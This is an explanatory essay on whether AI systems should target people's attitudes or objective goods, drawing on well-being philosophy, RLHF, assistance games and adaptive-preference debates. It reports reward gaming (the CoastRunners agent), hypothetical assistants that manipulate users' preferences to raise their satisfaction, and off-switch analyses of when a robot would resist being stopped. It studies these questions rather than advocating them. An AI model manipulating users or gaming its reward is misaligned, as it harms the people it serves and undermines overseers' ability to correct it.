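# Attitude-based and objective targets for AI: the risk of manipulation against the burden of specification

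## What attitude-based and objective targets are

An AI system built to benefit people needs a target. AI alignment studies how to make such systems act in line with what people want, or with what is good for them. Those two can differ, so *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats "alignment with what?" as one of the field's key questions. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) sets out six possible answers. A system could follow a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational, her interests "objectively speaking", or a set of moral values. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these, partly because other people's claims have to count too. The dispute between attitude-based and objective targets is narrower, since it concerns what it takes to benefit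 one person.

An **attitude-based target** is a goal that an AI system meets when a person wants, approves of, endorses or is satisfied with the result. An **objective target** is a goal that the system meets or misses depending on facts that hold regardless of the person's attitudes toward them, such as facts about her health, knowledge or abilities.

With an attitude-based target, the person supplies the standard herself, so nobody has to write down what a good life contains, but the system can succeed by changing her mind. Changing her mind doesn't help the system meet an objective target, but someone has to write down the standard and find a way to measure it, and a capable system will exploit whatever they got wrong.

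### The test

One question separates the two kinds of target: would success change if only the person's attitudes changed?

Suppose a man with high blood pressure stops caring about it and nothing else changes. He is now closer to meeting a target of being content with his blood pressure, but no closer to meeting a target of a reading below a certain figure. In real life, a man who stops caring may also stop taking his pills, which raises the reading. Attitudes can affect almost anything in a person's life in this way, so the test sets such effects aside and checks whether meeting the target still depends on the attitude.

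Philosophers of well-being have long drawn a similar distinction. They study what is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else. In *Subjective theories of well-being*, Heathwood (2014) starts from a list of plausible goods, such as health, knowledge, friendship and freedom, and observes that most people want all of them. The question is whether we want these things because they are good for us, or whether they are good for us because we want them. Subjectivists hold that nothing benefits a person unless it involves some favourable attitude of hers, or "pro-attitude", such as wanting, liking, valuing or caring about something. Objectivists hold that at least one basic good involves no such attitude. Both camps can accept every item on the list and still disagree about why it is good for people.

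An objective target can be a mental state. Knowledge is at least partly mental, as Heathwood points out, yet a person can have it without caring that she does. An objective target also need not be easy to measure or beyond dispute. In *Objectivity/Subjectivity of Values*, Raibley finds a difficulty with each of several published ways of distinguishing the objective from the subjective, and concludes that there may be no neat and precise one. A rough distinction is enough to sort most AI targets, but pleasure is a hard case.

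### Desire, satisfaction and pleasure

Desire theories of well-being, the clearest attitude-based theories, hold that what is good in itself for a person is getting what she wants. What she wants has to actually happen, but *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2016) explains that she need not know of it or feel anything when it does. On this view, a woman who wants to write a great novel gains nothing from falsely believing that she has written one. An AI system that aimed to fulfill her desires therefore could not succeed by lying to her about the results, but it could still succeed by getting her to want something easier.

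A system has more room to manipulate satisfaction. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) describes life-satisfaction theories as holding that a person's well-being depends on her own judgement of how well her life is going. A system can raise that judgement by lowering her expectations or giving her false good news. Researchers in economics and psychology often rely on such ratings, so a developer looking for a ready-made measure of benefit is likely to find them early.

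Some theorists count only the desires a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. A target defined this way is still attitude-based, because what she would want determines it. Talking the actual person into something need not change what she would want under those conditions, though a deep enough change in her tastes could.

Raibley classifies theories that list several basic goods as objective, along with the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. These theories all allow that some things are directly good for a person whether or not she desires or enjoys them.

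Hedonism, the view that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, can be objective or attitude-based, depending on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a particular feeling, like an itch, then a person can have it without wanting or liking it, and hedonism is objective. If pleasure consists in a favourable attitude toward an experience, hedonism is attitude-based. Heathwood insists that this is more than a difference in labels, because on the first reading hedonists have to say that a feeling can benefit someone who finds nothing attractive in it.

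If pleasure is a feeling, a target of producing pleasure passes the test for being objective, but a system could still produce the feeling directly, with a drug or by stimulating the brain. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people whatever experiences they think most valuable while they lie plugged in without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry treats his case as a weighty objection to hedonism, but holds that philosophers use it to dismiss hedonism too quickly. Whatever the case proves about well-being, it shows a limit of the test. An objective target makes it pointless to change what a person thinks of the outcome, but a system could still alter her in other ways if the target is a state of her mind or body.

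### Attitudes as the benefit and as evidence of it

People who say that an AI system should "go by what users want" may think that benefit consists in getting what one wants. Or they may think that benefit is something else, but that wants are a good sign of it, because people usually know their own lives better than anyone else does.

Economists moved from the second view to the first during the twentieth century. In Heathwood's account, the early welfare economist A.C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but proposed to measure those states indirectly, through people's desires and the money they would pay. Later economists dropped his view of welfare and equated well-being with the satisfaction of preferences. John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate criterion of what is good for that person.

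Some AI researchers also defend the evidential view. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons. Preferences are therefore evidence of those things and can serve as a proxy for them, but should not be the target themselves. Gabriel is more sceptical about preferences inferred from behaviour, and calls their satisfaction at best a "very weak proxy" for something like happiness or autonomy. People make bad choices, and they also limit their wants to what seems available (philosophers call the result an adaptive preference).

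The difference between treating an attitude as evidence of a benefit and treating it as the benefit itself becomes clear when someone interferes with the attitude. A doctor who asks a patient whether her knee hurts less treats the answer as evidence about the knee. If a friend has talked the patient into not complaining, her answer is weaker evidence, and the knee is as bad as before. But if the attitude is itself the benefit, it is much less clear that anything has gone wrong when the attitude changes, because the person now wants something else and has it.

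Whether a system has an attitude-based or an objective target depends on what counts as success in its training, not on what its developer believes about benefit. A developer may be convinced that benefit is objective and regard users' ratings only as evidence of how much the product helps them, but train on the ratings because they are easy to collect. The system then still has an attitude-based target, because whatever raises the ratings counts as success.

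### How a target gets into a machine

An *optimizer* is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on its target. A common way to build one is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a number called the *reward signal* in return, and adjusts its behaviour to maximize the total over time. The reward signal alone determines what counts as a good or bad outcome in training.

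The number usually measures something close to the goal rather than the goal itself. A measurable quantity that stands in for what people want is called a *proxy*. Gabriel recalls that researchers trained an agent to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The agent went in circles, collecting points, and never finished the race. The score was a proxy for racing well, and it may have looked like a good one until an agent optimized it hard.

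A chatbot has no built-in score of this kind. Developers could write a scoring rule by hand, but it is hard to say in a formula what makes an answer good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, puts a learned model of people's preferences where the hand-written rule would have been. In outline:

1. People look at two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer.
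2. A second program, the *reward model*, learns from many such comparisons to give any answer a number. In the standard version, known as Bradley–Terry, the gap between two numbers corresponds to the odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of two points means a probability of about 88%.
3. The chatbot trains against the reward model, which supplies the reward signal.

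The middle step is needed because training samples too many answers for people to judge them all as they appear. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the consequence: training treats the learned score as if it were the objective, although the score is an estimate of human preference from a limited set of comparisons.

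Under heavy optimization, a reward model's score stops tracking what it stands for. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a good measure tends to stop being one once it becomes a target. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of long, confident-sounding answers that score well but help no more than shorter ones. It describes the true goal as "actual user satisfaction", which is itself an attitude. A perfect reward model would therefore close the gap between its score and the user's satisfaction, but not the gap between her satisfaction and what is good for her.

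### An invented example: Ana learns Portuguese

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to help her learn Portuguese, and the assistant has three options. Each option gets two made-up scores out of ten, one for how satisfied Ana is after a few months and one for how well she does on a vocabulary test at that point.

| What the assistant does | Ana's satisfaction | Vocabulary test |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches her well | 7 | 7 |
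| Persuades her that languages are not worth learning | 9 | 1 |
| Drills only the words on the test | 4 | 9 |

If the assistant optimizes Ana's satisfaction, it will choose persuasion. She will have her evenings back, no longer mind that she can't speak Portuguese, and be sincerely pleased with the outcome. If it optimizes the test, it will choose drilling. She will know the words the examiner happened to pick, but she will be bored and may be unable to order lunch in Lisbon. Ana asked to be taught well, but the assistant won't do that under either target because it comes second in both columns.

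The two targets fail for different reasons. Persuasion gets the highest satisfaction score because the assistant changed the attitude being measured. Measuring Ana's satisfaction more accurately wouldn't fix this, since the 9 in the first column is already accurate. Drilling gets the highest test score because the test was a poor proxy for knowing Portuguese, and good teaching might score highest on a better test, such as one that included a conversation.

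Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it, so the persuasion was not necessarily manipulation. The assistant might have given Ana honest reasons to spend her time on something else, or it might have played on her fear of looking foolish. If she ends up equally content, the satisfaction score is 9 in both cases.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than continually encouraging good habits. So it supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied, though she might have found that outcome horrifying when she made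 the request. This is a thought experiment too, and neither case is evidence of how often real systems behave this way.

### Where the two sides part

Supporters of attitude-based targets and of objective ones can agree that the assistant served Ana badly. Most of their disagreement about what follows from this concerns four questions.

- **Do induced desires count?** Ana now wants free evenings and has them. If that is a real benefit to her, persuasion did her some good, and the complaint against it has to rest on how the assistant went about it or on what she wanted before.
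- **Can designers remove the incentive to influence people and still let attitudes set the target?** They might score the outcome by what Ana wanted at the start, for instance. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which preferences to count and found flaws in all of them. Some lead to undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing.
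- **How badly does each target fail in practice?** A rigged vocabulary test wastes Ana's time, and she can see that it does. It is less obvious that she would ever notice the persuasion. How much either matters depends on how real systems behave when developers train them on approval or on written standards.
- **Can anyone apply a standard without a judge who can be swayed?** A computer can mark a vocabulary test. "Speaks good Portuguese" needs an examiner, and an optimizer that can talk Ana round may be able to talk the examiner round as well.

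## The case for letting people's own attitudes set the target

Many economists, philosophers and AI researchers think that a person's own attitudes should set the target, even though they know about cases like Ana's, in which an assistant aiming at her satisfaction does best by talking her out of learning Portuguese. They argue that no outside standard has the authority to override a person's own, and that a benefit has to mean something to the person who gets it. They also argue that people know things about their own lives that no designer does, and can object when the result is bad.

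### Authority

Harsanyi's *principle of preference autonomy* is that a person's own wants are the ultimate criterion of his good. He defends it mostly by attacking the alternatives, in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He argues that hedonism rests on outdated psychology, because when he gives a friend a present, his main aim is to please the friend, not himself. He also rejects the philosopher G.E. Moore's view that the good consists of worthwhile states of mind, such as those involved in art and friendship. People plainly want other things too, and Harsanyi can't see how anyone could prove that they shouldn't.

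Harsanyi accepts that people sometimes want the wrong things. But he can make sense of the claim that what a person wants is "bad for him" only as a claim that it conflicts with what that person prefers "at some deeper level". He is therefore one of the theorists who count only informed and carefully reasoned preferences, which he calls a person's *true* preferences, as opposed to the *manifest* preferences that show in behaviour.

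Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for the wrong drug because he thinks it works best. Giving him the right one respects what he would prefer if he knew the medical facts. Harsanyi lets even a drug addict determine what is in his own interest, whether he seriously wants to quit or decides that he is better off carrying on, provided he has thought hard about the facts.

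de Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, finds the principle disturbing but grants that it remains immensely influential in welfare economics. Part of its appeal is that it protects people from officials and designers who think they know better. That protection doesn't require the whole principle, though. Nobody should overrule Ana about how she spends her evenings, but she may still be wrong about what is good for her, just as voters have the right to elect a bad mayor. Sen and Williams press the point with a person under a harsh regime who lacks the courage to want freedom, or the experience that would lead her to want it. Freedom could be valuable to her anyway, they argue, though desire theorists have replies to cases of this kind.

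Moving from actual to true preferences also creates problems for an AI designer. Harsanyi concedes that nobody can observe true preferences directly, so whoever estimates what Ron would want if he knew more can easily slip in their own idea of what is sensible. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasons for replacing actual preferences with informed ones should have led him to replace those with happiness, partly because a person's informed preferences include concern for others, whose welfare then gets counted more than once.

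### Resonance

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton wrote that whatever is good in itself for a person must connect with something he would find compelling or attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. To suppose otherwise would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* gives the example of a woman whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family manipulates her, and whose religion only shames her. It would be odd to insist that her work, family and religion are good for her, even though such things are good for many people.

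Heathwood uses the same thought to support the desire theory. Nearly everyone wants knowledge and friendship, so a desire theorist can explain why they look like objective goods. For a strange person with no interest at all in either, Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that they would have no benefit as that they would have some.

Railton's claim supports less than a full attitude-based target, because it gives only a necessary condition. If something doesn't appeal to Ana at all, it isn't good for her. It doesn't follow that whatever appeals to her is good for her, or that it is better for her the more it appeals to her. Sen and Williams similarly distinguish between desire as a condition for something to matter at all and desire as the measure of how much it matters. They also point out that keeping only the condition has an awkward result, since something could be highly valuable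 to a person who wants it slightly and worth nothing to her once she stops wanting it.

Even the condition is hard to state. If only things that a person values can be good for her, then nothing is good for babies or cats, which don't seem able to value anything. Fanciullo also imagines someone who spends her life enjoying food, books and dancing but doesn't value enjoyment. He finds it hard to believe that her life is no better for her than one spent staring blankly at a wall. So he proposes a weaker condition, that a person must have some positive feeling in connection with the good, though not necessarily toward the good itself. Hedonists and believers in objective lists can accept that, and a designer could add it to an objective target as a check. For example, an AI could teach Ana Portuguese but stop if nothing about it appeals to her. Wall and Sobel (2020), in *A robust hybrid theory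 of well-being*, look for a role for resonance that doesn't make it a hard constraint on every benefit.

### Information

Someone who treats attitudes only as evidence of benefit can still want them to set the target, because written goals leave things out. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes how a self-driving car that puts safety above everything goes too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Programmers can add comfort and other goals, but the list always ends up incomplete. Dorsa Sadigh, a roboticist, told the magazine that she had often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The car was avoiding a moving object, as programmed, but any passenger would have wanted it to drive on, whether or not anyone had foreseen the bag.

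People's attitudes also show how much each thing matters to them, which is harder to write down than a list of the things that matter. Harsanyi's example is a man who risks his life to escape a despotic government that has tried to keep him out of university. His willingness to take that risk is good evidence of how much an education means to him. A designer who had put "education" on a list of goods would still have to guess how much weight to give it.

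Wants can carry this kind of information because people acquire them partly through experience. Harsanyi borrows an account from psychology on which behaviour that turns out well strengthens the drive to repeat it, and behaviour that frustrates us weakens it. The same process also produces mistakes. Someone who had a bad teacher may dislike a stranger years later for having the teacher's accent. People also misjudge their futures. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, observes that subjectivists tend to accept this, and gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart when the marriage would be doomed.

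A system with an objective target can use all of this evidence too, so the argument from information justifies scoring a system on attitudes themselves only where nobody can write down and measure anything better. Its supporters think this is the case in most areas of life.

### Correction

A wrong standard does more damage if nobody can stop the machine that is pursuing it. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) calls it a mistake to build machines that optimize a fixed objective, as engineers have done with nearly all AI systems. A capable machine with a wrong objective will keep pursuing it, and may act in advance to stop anyone from interfering. Russell illustrates the problem with people who get three wishes from a genie and always use the third to undo the first two.

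In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes three principles for building machines. A machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which for Russell includes requests, commands, permissions and doing nothing.

The formal version is an *assistance game*, whose players are a person and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences. In the basic version, she knows those preferences and the robot doesn't, so it starts by assigning a probability to each set of preferences she might have and updates these probabilities as it watches her. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version with many rounds, in which the assistant sees the person's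 actions but never her preferences.

It is hard to infer what people want from what they do. Russell notes that a machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed he was perfectly rational might conclude that he wanted to lose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that favouring simpler explanations of behaviour does not by itself rule out the possibility that people act to frustrate their own preferences.

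### Why an uncertain machine would ask first

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when a robot has a reason to let a person stop it. The robot can carry out a plan at once, announce the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose Ana's assistant could book her a non-refundable month at a language school in Lisbon. It gives a 60% chance that the month is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. Staying at home is worth 0. (The numbers are invented.)

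| | She would like it (60%) | She would hate it (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | +10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Ask first | +10 | 0 | 6.0 |

Asking is better by 3.2 points, which is exactly the expected harm it avoids, a 40% chance of losing 8. This holds much more generally. Call the plan's value to the person $U$, and assume that she allows every good plan and stops every bad one. The advantage of asking over the robot's best alternative is then

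$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

This is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks that the plan could turn out either way.

A robot that is already certain of what a person wants gains nothing by asking. If the assistant knew that Ana would love Lisbon, asking and booking would both earn 10, and any chance of her refusing by mistake would make booking better. Her mistakes also matter when the assistant is uncertain. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whatever her preference, then asking is worth $6 - 9.2e$, and booking is better once $e$ exceeds about 35%. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to show him a big red off switch.

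*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the warning that a robot has less reason to defer to people if it is too certain of what they want and knows that they are irrational.

The same arithmetic would work if the 10 and the −8 measured how much Portuguese Ana would learn instead of what she wants, as long as she could tell a good plan from a bad one. A system that was unsure which objective standard was correct would therefore have the same kind of reason to ask. The argument from correction favours attitude-based targets only to the extent that people judge their own preferences better than they judge their health or progress, which they often do.

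### When the system can change the attitudes

The calculation also assumes that Ana's preference doesn't change while the assistant decides what to do. Russell admits that a machine may "gradually mold" a person's preferences "in directions that make them easier to satisfy", as culture and propaganda already do on behalf of those in power. He lists preventing this among the open problems of his approach.

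Suppose the assistant in the Lisbon case could also spend a few weeks influencing Ana until she is sure to value the month at +10, and then ask her. If its score depends on the preferences she ends up with, this earns 10, compared with 6 for asking honestly. If its score depends on the preferences she started with, the expected value falls back to 2.8, because she now says yes even when the month is bad for her by those original preferences. Uncertainty about Ana's preferences therefore protects her only if the assistant is uncertain about the right ones, in this case the ones she started with. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* allows preferences to change from round to round, but an assistant that can cope with such changes may still have a reason to cause them.

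Russell thinks the algorithms that choose what people see on social media already change their users. Ashton and Franklin (2022) quote his claim in *Human Compatible* that such an algorithm learns to modify the user's mind in order to maximize its own reward. That claim about what algorithms learn needs its own evidence, but there is more direct evidence that feeds can affect people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed.

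Even if a system can shape attitudes, the argument from authority is still a reason not to impose a designer's standard on Ana. But it does little to protect her from the assistant, because her new wants seem to be as much her own as the old ones were. Harsanyi excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's urge to keep washing his hands or a fashionable taste that someone has talked himself into. But he discusses only compulsion and self-deception, and a want that an assistant has patiently cultivated may involve neither.

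The resonance requirement also still holds. If Ana doesn't care about something, it is no better for her just because a machine could have made her care about it. But the requirement becomes an easy test for the machine to pass, since the machine can change what she cares about.

The arguments from information and correction lose much more force, because both rely on the assistant learning from reactions that it hasn't manipulated. The better it knows Ana, the more easily it can manipulate hers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports learning what each user wants, but warns that such a model would know which arguments and emotional appeals work best on that user. The model might then gradually shift the user's preferences toward whatever is commercially or politically valuable, which the paper calls "preference laundering".

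Ana would complain about a course she hated, and the assistant could then be corrected. Once the assistant has persuaded her to like the course, she doesn't object, and her contentment counts as evidence that the assistant served her well. What she said before the assistant began to influence her is still good evidence, and so is the opinion of a friend who has never spoken to it, but a target that scores only her final satisfaction ignores both.

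## Adaptive preferences and the argument against attitudes as the measure of benefit

People often stop wanting what they can't have. If wants settle what is good for a person, then losing a want seems to be as good as satisfying it. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) uses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour to object to versions of utilitarianism that judge an arrangement by how far it satisfies people's wants. His argument, first published in the collection that Sen and Williams edited, runs roughly as follows.

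1. We should judge an arrangement by how far it satisfies people's wants, wherever those wants came from. (This is the view under attack.)
2. The fox doesn't want the grapes, because he thinks they are sour.
3. So keeping him from the grapes costs him nothing.
4. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them.
5. If an arrangement has itself produced a want, that want can't justify the arrangement.
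6. So the arrangement needs some other justification, and the first premise is wrong as it stands.

The argument depends mainly on the fifth step. Suppose a firm never promotes women and defends itself by pointing out that the women who work there don't want promotion. If they lost interest because they saw that they had no chance, the firm can't use their lack of interest as an excuse. But this step concerns what can justify an arrangement, not whether the women, or the fox, would be better off with the thing they no longer want. Elster can stop there because he is asking why want satisfaction should be the criterion of "justice and social choice", but showing that the fox has lost something good for him takes a further argument.

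The fable is also a slightly inaccurate illustration, as Richard Holton notes in his preface to the 2016 edition, because the grapes aren't sour and the fox is mistaken. Harsanyi, who counts only informed preferences, could correct the mistake and expect the fox to want the grapes again. A fox who knows the grapes are sweet and no longer wants them is a harder case, because he has no false belief to correct.

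### Adaptation and other ways of changing one's mind

Elster doesn't object to every preference that changes with a person's circumstances. He separates adaptation from five processes that resemble it.

| Process | Example | How it differs from adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | A farm labourer moves to the city, gets to know it and comes to prefer it | Moving him back does not bring back the old preference |
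| Character planning | A Stoic trains herself to want only what she can have | She does it deliberately |
| Manipulation | Rulers instil contentment in their subjects | Someone else causes the change |
| Precommitment | A couple marries to make it harder to leave each other on a whim | The preference causes the restriction, not the other way round |
| Wishful thinking | A man who misses a promotion decides that his bosses fear his ability | He changes his view of the facts, not of what the job is worth |

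If the labourer learned something in the city, Elster thinks his new preference should count for more than his old one, because he now knows both ways of life. If he only got used to the city, he would get used to the countryside again, and his preferences give no reason to put him in one place rather than the other. Elster admits that reversibility is a rough test of whether someone has learned, because an addict's preferences can also be hard to reverse, and people sometimes lose preferences they gained by learning.

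The Stoic and the fox both end up wanting only what they can have. The Stoic does this deliberately, whereas the fox's wants change "behind his back", driven by the need to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster thinks the results tend to differ too. People who plan their own characters usually learn to see more good in what they have, while those whose wants adapt belittle what they lack and often end up wanting even less than they could get.

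Elster condemns the deliberate manipulation of other people's wants because it damages their autonomy. But he doubts that such manipulation explains why oppressed people accept their situation. Their resignation benefits their rulers, but he thinks it arises because they would find constant frustration unbearable.

He thinks that adaptation damages autonomy too, though he concedes that he has no definition of an autonomous want. He offers two partial tests instead. If a woman wants to do something, and knows that she is free not to do it, then necessity hasn't shaped her want. The second test, which he proposes only tentatively, compares her preferences under two different sets of options. Write $x\,P_1\,y$ if she prefers $x$ to $y$ when the first set is available, and $x\,P_2\,y$ if she does so when the second is. Her preferences fail the test if, for some $x$ and $y$,

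$$x\,P_1\,y \quad\text{and}\quad y\,P_2\,x.$$

In Elster's example, a free man would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is in the camp, he most wants to be a guard and least wants to be a prisoner. His preference between those two has reversed, so he fails Elster's test. If he had become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would credit him with real Stoic self-mastery. But learning can reverse a preference too. A woman who dreaded the countryside until she lived there would also fail, so the test helps only if we already know that the change didn't come from learning.

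The philosopher Ben Colburn agrees with Elster that the problem with adaptive preferences is a loss of autonomy, and tries to explain why. In his account, an adaptive preference has a cause that must stay hidden from the person who has the preference. If the fox saw that he disliked the grapes only because he couldn't reach them, he could hardly go on thinking that they were sour. The fox therefore hasn't decided on the preference for himself, whereas the Stoic has. This explanation doesn't require any view about whether grapes are good for foxes.

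Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, sees the appeal of defining adaptive preferences by a lack of autonomy, because public institutions could then question some preferences without taking sides on how people should live. But she argues, with examples from development work, that this test picks out the wrong preferences. It could exclude the preferences of a woman who understands exactly why she settles for very little, and include harmless tastes whose origins people have never thought about. Khader suggests that we can't identify adaptive preferences without a theory of what is good for people, which the appeal to autonomy was meant to avoid.

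### Elster's two complaints

Elster applies his argument to the question of whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the British. Suppose it raised people's incomes but raised their wants faster. The invented numbers below show the total satisfaction from three ways of life, measured first by people's wants before industrialization and then by their wants afterwards.

| | Pre-industrial life | Industrial life | Industrial life with larger benefits |
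|---|---|---|---|
| By the old wants | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| By the new wants | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Elster first objects that adaptive wants give no guidance. Pre-industrial life is better than industrial life by the wants people had before industrialization, but worse by the wants they had afterward. If we know only how people rank their options, we cannot say which life is better. Holton describes the extreme case, in which people's wants adapt completely to whatever happens, so any policy would satisfy them.

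A utilitarian who can measure how satisfied people are does get an answer. She scores pre-industrial life with the old wants at 8 and industrial life with the new wants at 6, and concludes that the country should not have industrialized. Elster's second complaint is that this is a bad answer. He argues that people who have begun to want more have gained autonomy, and that the smallest loss of welfare can't always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. We wouldn't solve social problems by handing out tranquillizers, and he thinks it is no better if people tranquillize themselves by adapting.

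Elster concedes to the utilitarian that the industrial population has less welfare, but holds that something else can matter more. Holton's version of the complaint is stronger because, unlike Elster's, it denies that satisfaction measures benefit. He writes that the fox "would have done better if we'd given him the grapes", however well he made the best of things.

Elster also admits a gap in his argument. The frustration might have come from unrealistic hopes instead of new wants. A well-known study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were better, and the sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive expectations. A utilitarian can discount frustration that rests on false beliefs. If she did so here, she might have judged industrial life better than pre-industrial life, and the example would no longer count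 against her.

### Deprivation that people stop noticing

The stronger claim is easier to defend for people who lack food or medicine. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argues that people who have always been poor may not know that things could be different, or may have given up hope. It makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and want only what seems possible, because this protects them from disappointment. Their deprivation then hardly shows in a measure of happiness or satisfied desire. But Sen insists that someone who is underfed and overworked is still deeply deprived.

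If an interviewer asks a typical woman in an Indian village about her own welfare, she may not understand the question, or may answer by describing how her family is doing. Some anthropologists concluded from this that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such a society. Sen replies that perceptions of this kind vary within a society and can change quickly, for example when women take paid work outside the home. Illness and hunger are also bad for a woman whether or not she has formed a view of her own welfare. And a lack of protest is weak evidence that there is no inequality, since inequalities often last because the people at the bottom have come to accept them.

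A woman who thinks little of her own interests may also end up with less. Sen treats a household as a bargain, and starts from a model by the mathematician John Nash in which two people choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. Suppose that a couple has ten units of food if they cooperate and none if they don't. (The numbers are again invented.) If each of them counts only what he or she eats, they get five units each. Now suppose that the wife counts every unit her husband eats as worth a quarter of a unit to her. If she gets $s$ units, the product is

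$$\left(s + \tfrac{10-s}{4}\right)(10-s),$$

which is largest when $s$ is 3⅓. By her own reckoning she still gains five units, but she eats a third less than before. So if we measured how well she was doing by her own perception, we would miss the loss completely.

Sen also uses sex ratios, which can be measured without asking anyone how she feels. There were 1.03 women for every man in the Indian state of Kerala, but only 0.87 in Haryana. He calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched the African average.

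Sen's best-known example about self-reports comes from Singur, near Calcutta, where the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people's health in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) reported that widows were far less likely than widowers to describe their own health as poor. Sen took this as a sign that the widows had learned to expect little, not that they were healthier.

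The survey supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. It is evidence against relying on what people report about their condition, but weaker evidence about whether getting what they want would benefit them. A widow who calls herself well may have a low standard for being well, or may not know that she is ill. She could still want to be healthy as much as any widower does. In Elster's terms, she may have misjudged the facts without changing her preferences.

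Later research in India confirms that self-reports can mislead, but also shows that the cause is hard to identify. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of their own health with their diagnostic test results. The reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, though, so some of the gap may be due to people not knowing they had it. Richer Indians report more illness than poorer ones, even though poorer people have higher death rates, according to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* This fits Sen's account, but richer people also see doctors more often and so learn more about their illnesses.

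Widows also don't always report better health. Agrawal and Keshri (2014), in *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India*, found 13% more illness among older widows than among older widowers in a 2004 national survey. We therefore can't assume that widows in general play down their illnesses, or that a particular widow who says she is well is doing so.

### Would they choose something better?

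Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes an Indian woman, Vasanti, whose husband abused her. Vasanti found the abuse painful, but thought that women who depended on men and had moved into their husbands' homes had to put up with it. It had not yet occurred to her that her husband was violating her rights. Nussbaum also describes Jayamma, who did heavy work at a brick kiln for less pay than the men and didn't protest.

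Nussbaum concludes that a preference for putting up with abuse shouldn't have the same role in social policy as a preference for defending one's bodily integrity. She argues that a theory giving all existing preferences the same standing can't support radical criticism of unjust institutions. She would judge institutions by a list of central human capabilities instead.

Baber (2017) replies in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that critics of this kind misunderstand what a preference is. A preference ranks one option against another, and a woman can put up with something she ranks very low. If Vasanti stayed because she had no money and nowhere to go, she preferred an abusive marriage to destitution, but not necessarily to a marriage without abuse or to a home and an income of her own. Baber thinks that the people in Nussbaum's examples would choose a better life if it were available and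 they knew about it. A preference theorist can therefore say that they are badly off because they aren't getting what they would rank higher.

Baber accepts that someone who has really acquired a taste for the life she is stuck with is usually better off if that taste is satisfied than if it is frustrated. On Baber's view, if she is still badly off, it is because she can't get alternatives that she too would find more desirable. This is plausible for most of the cases in the literature. For example, it is hard to believe that Jayamma would have turned down equal pay.

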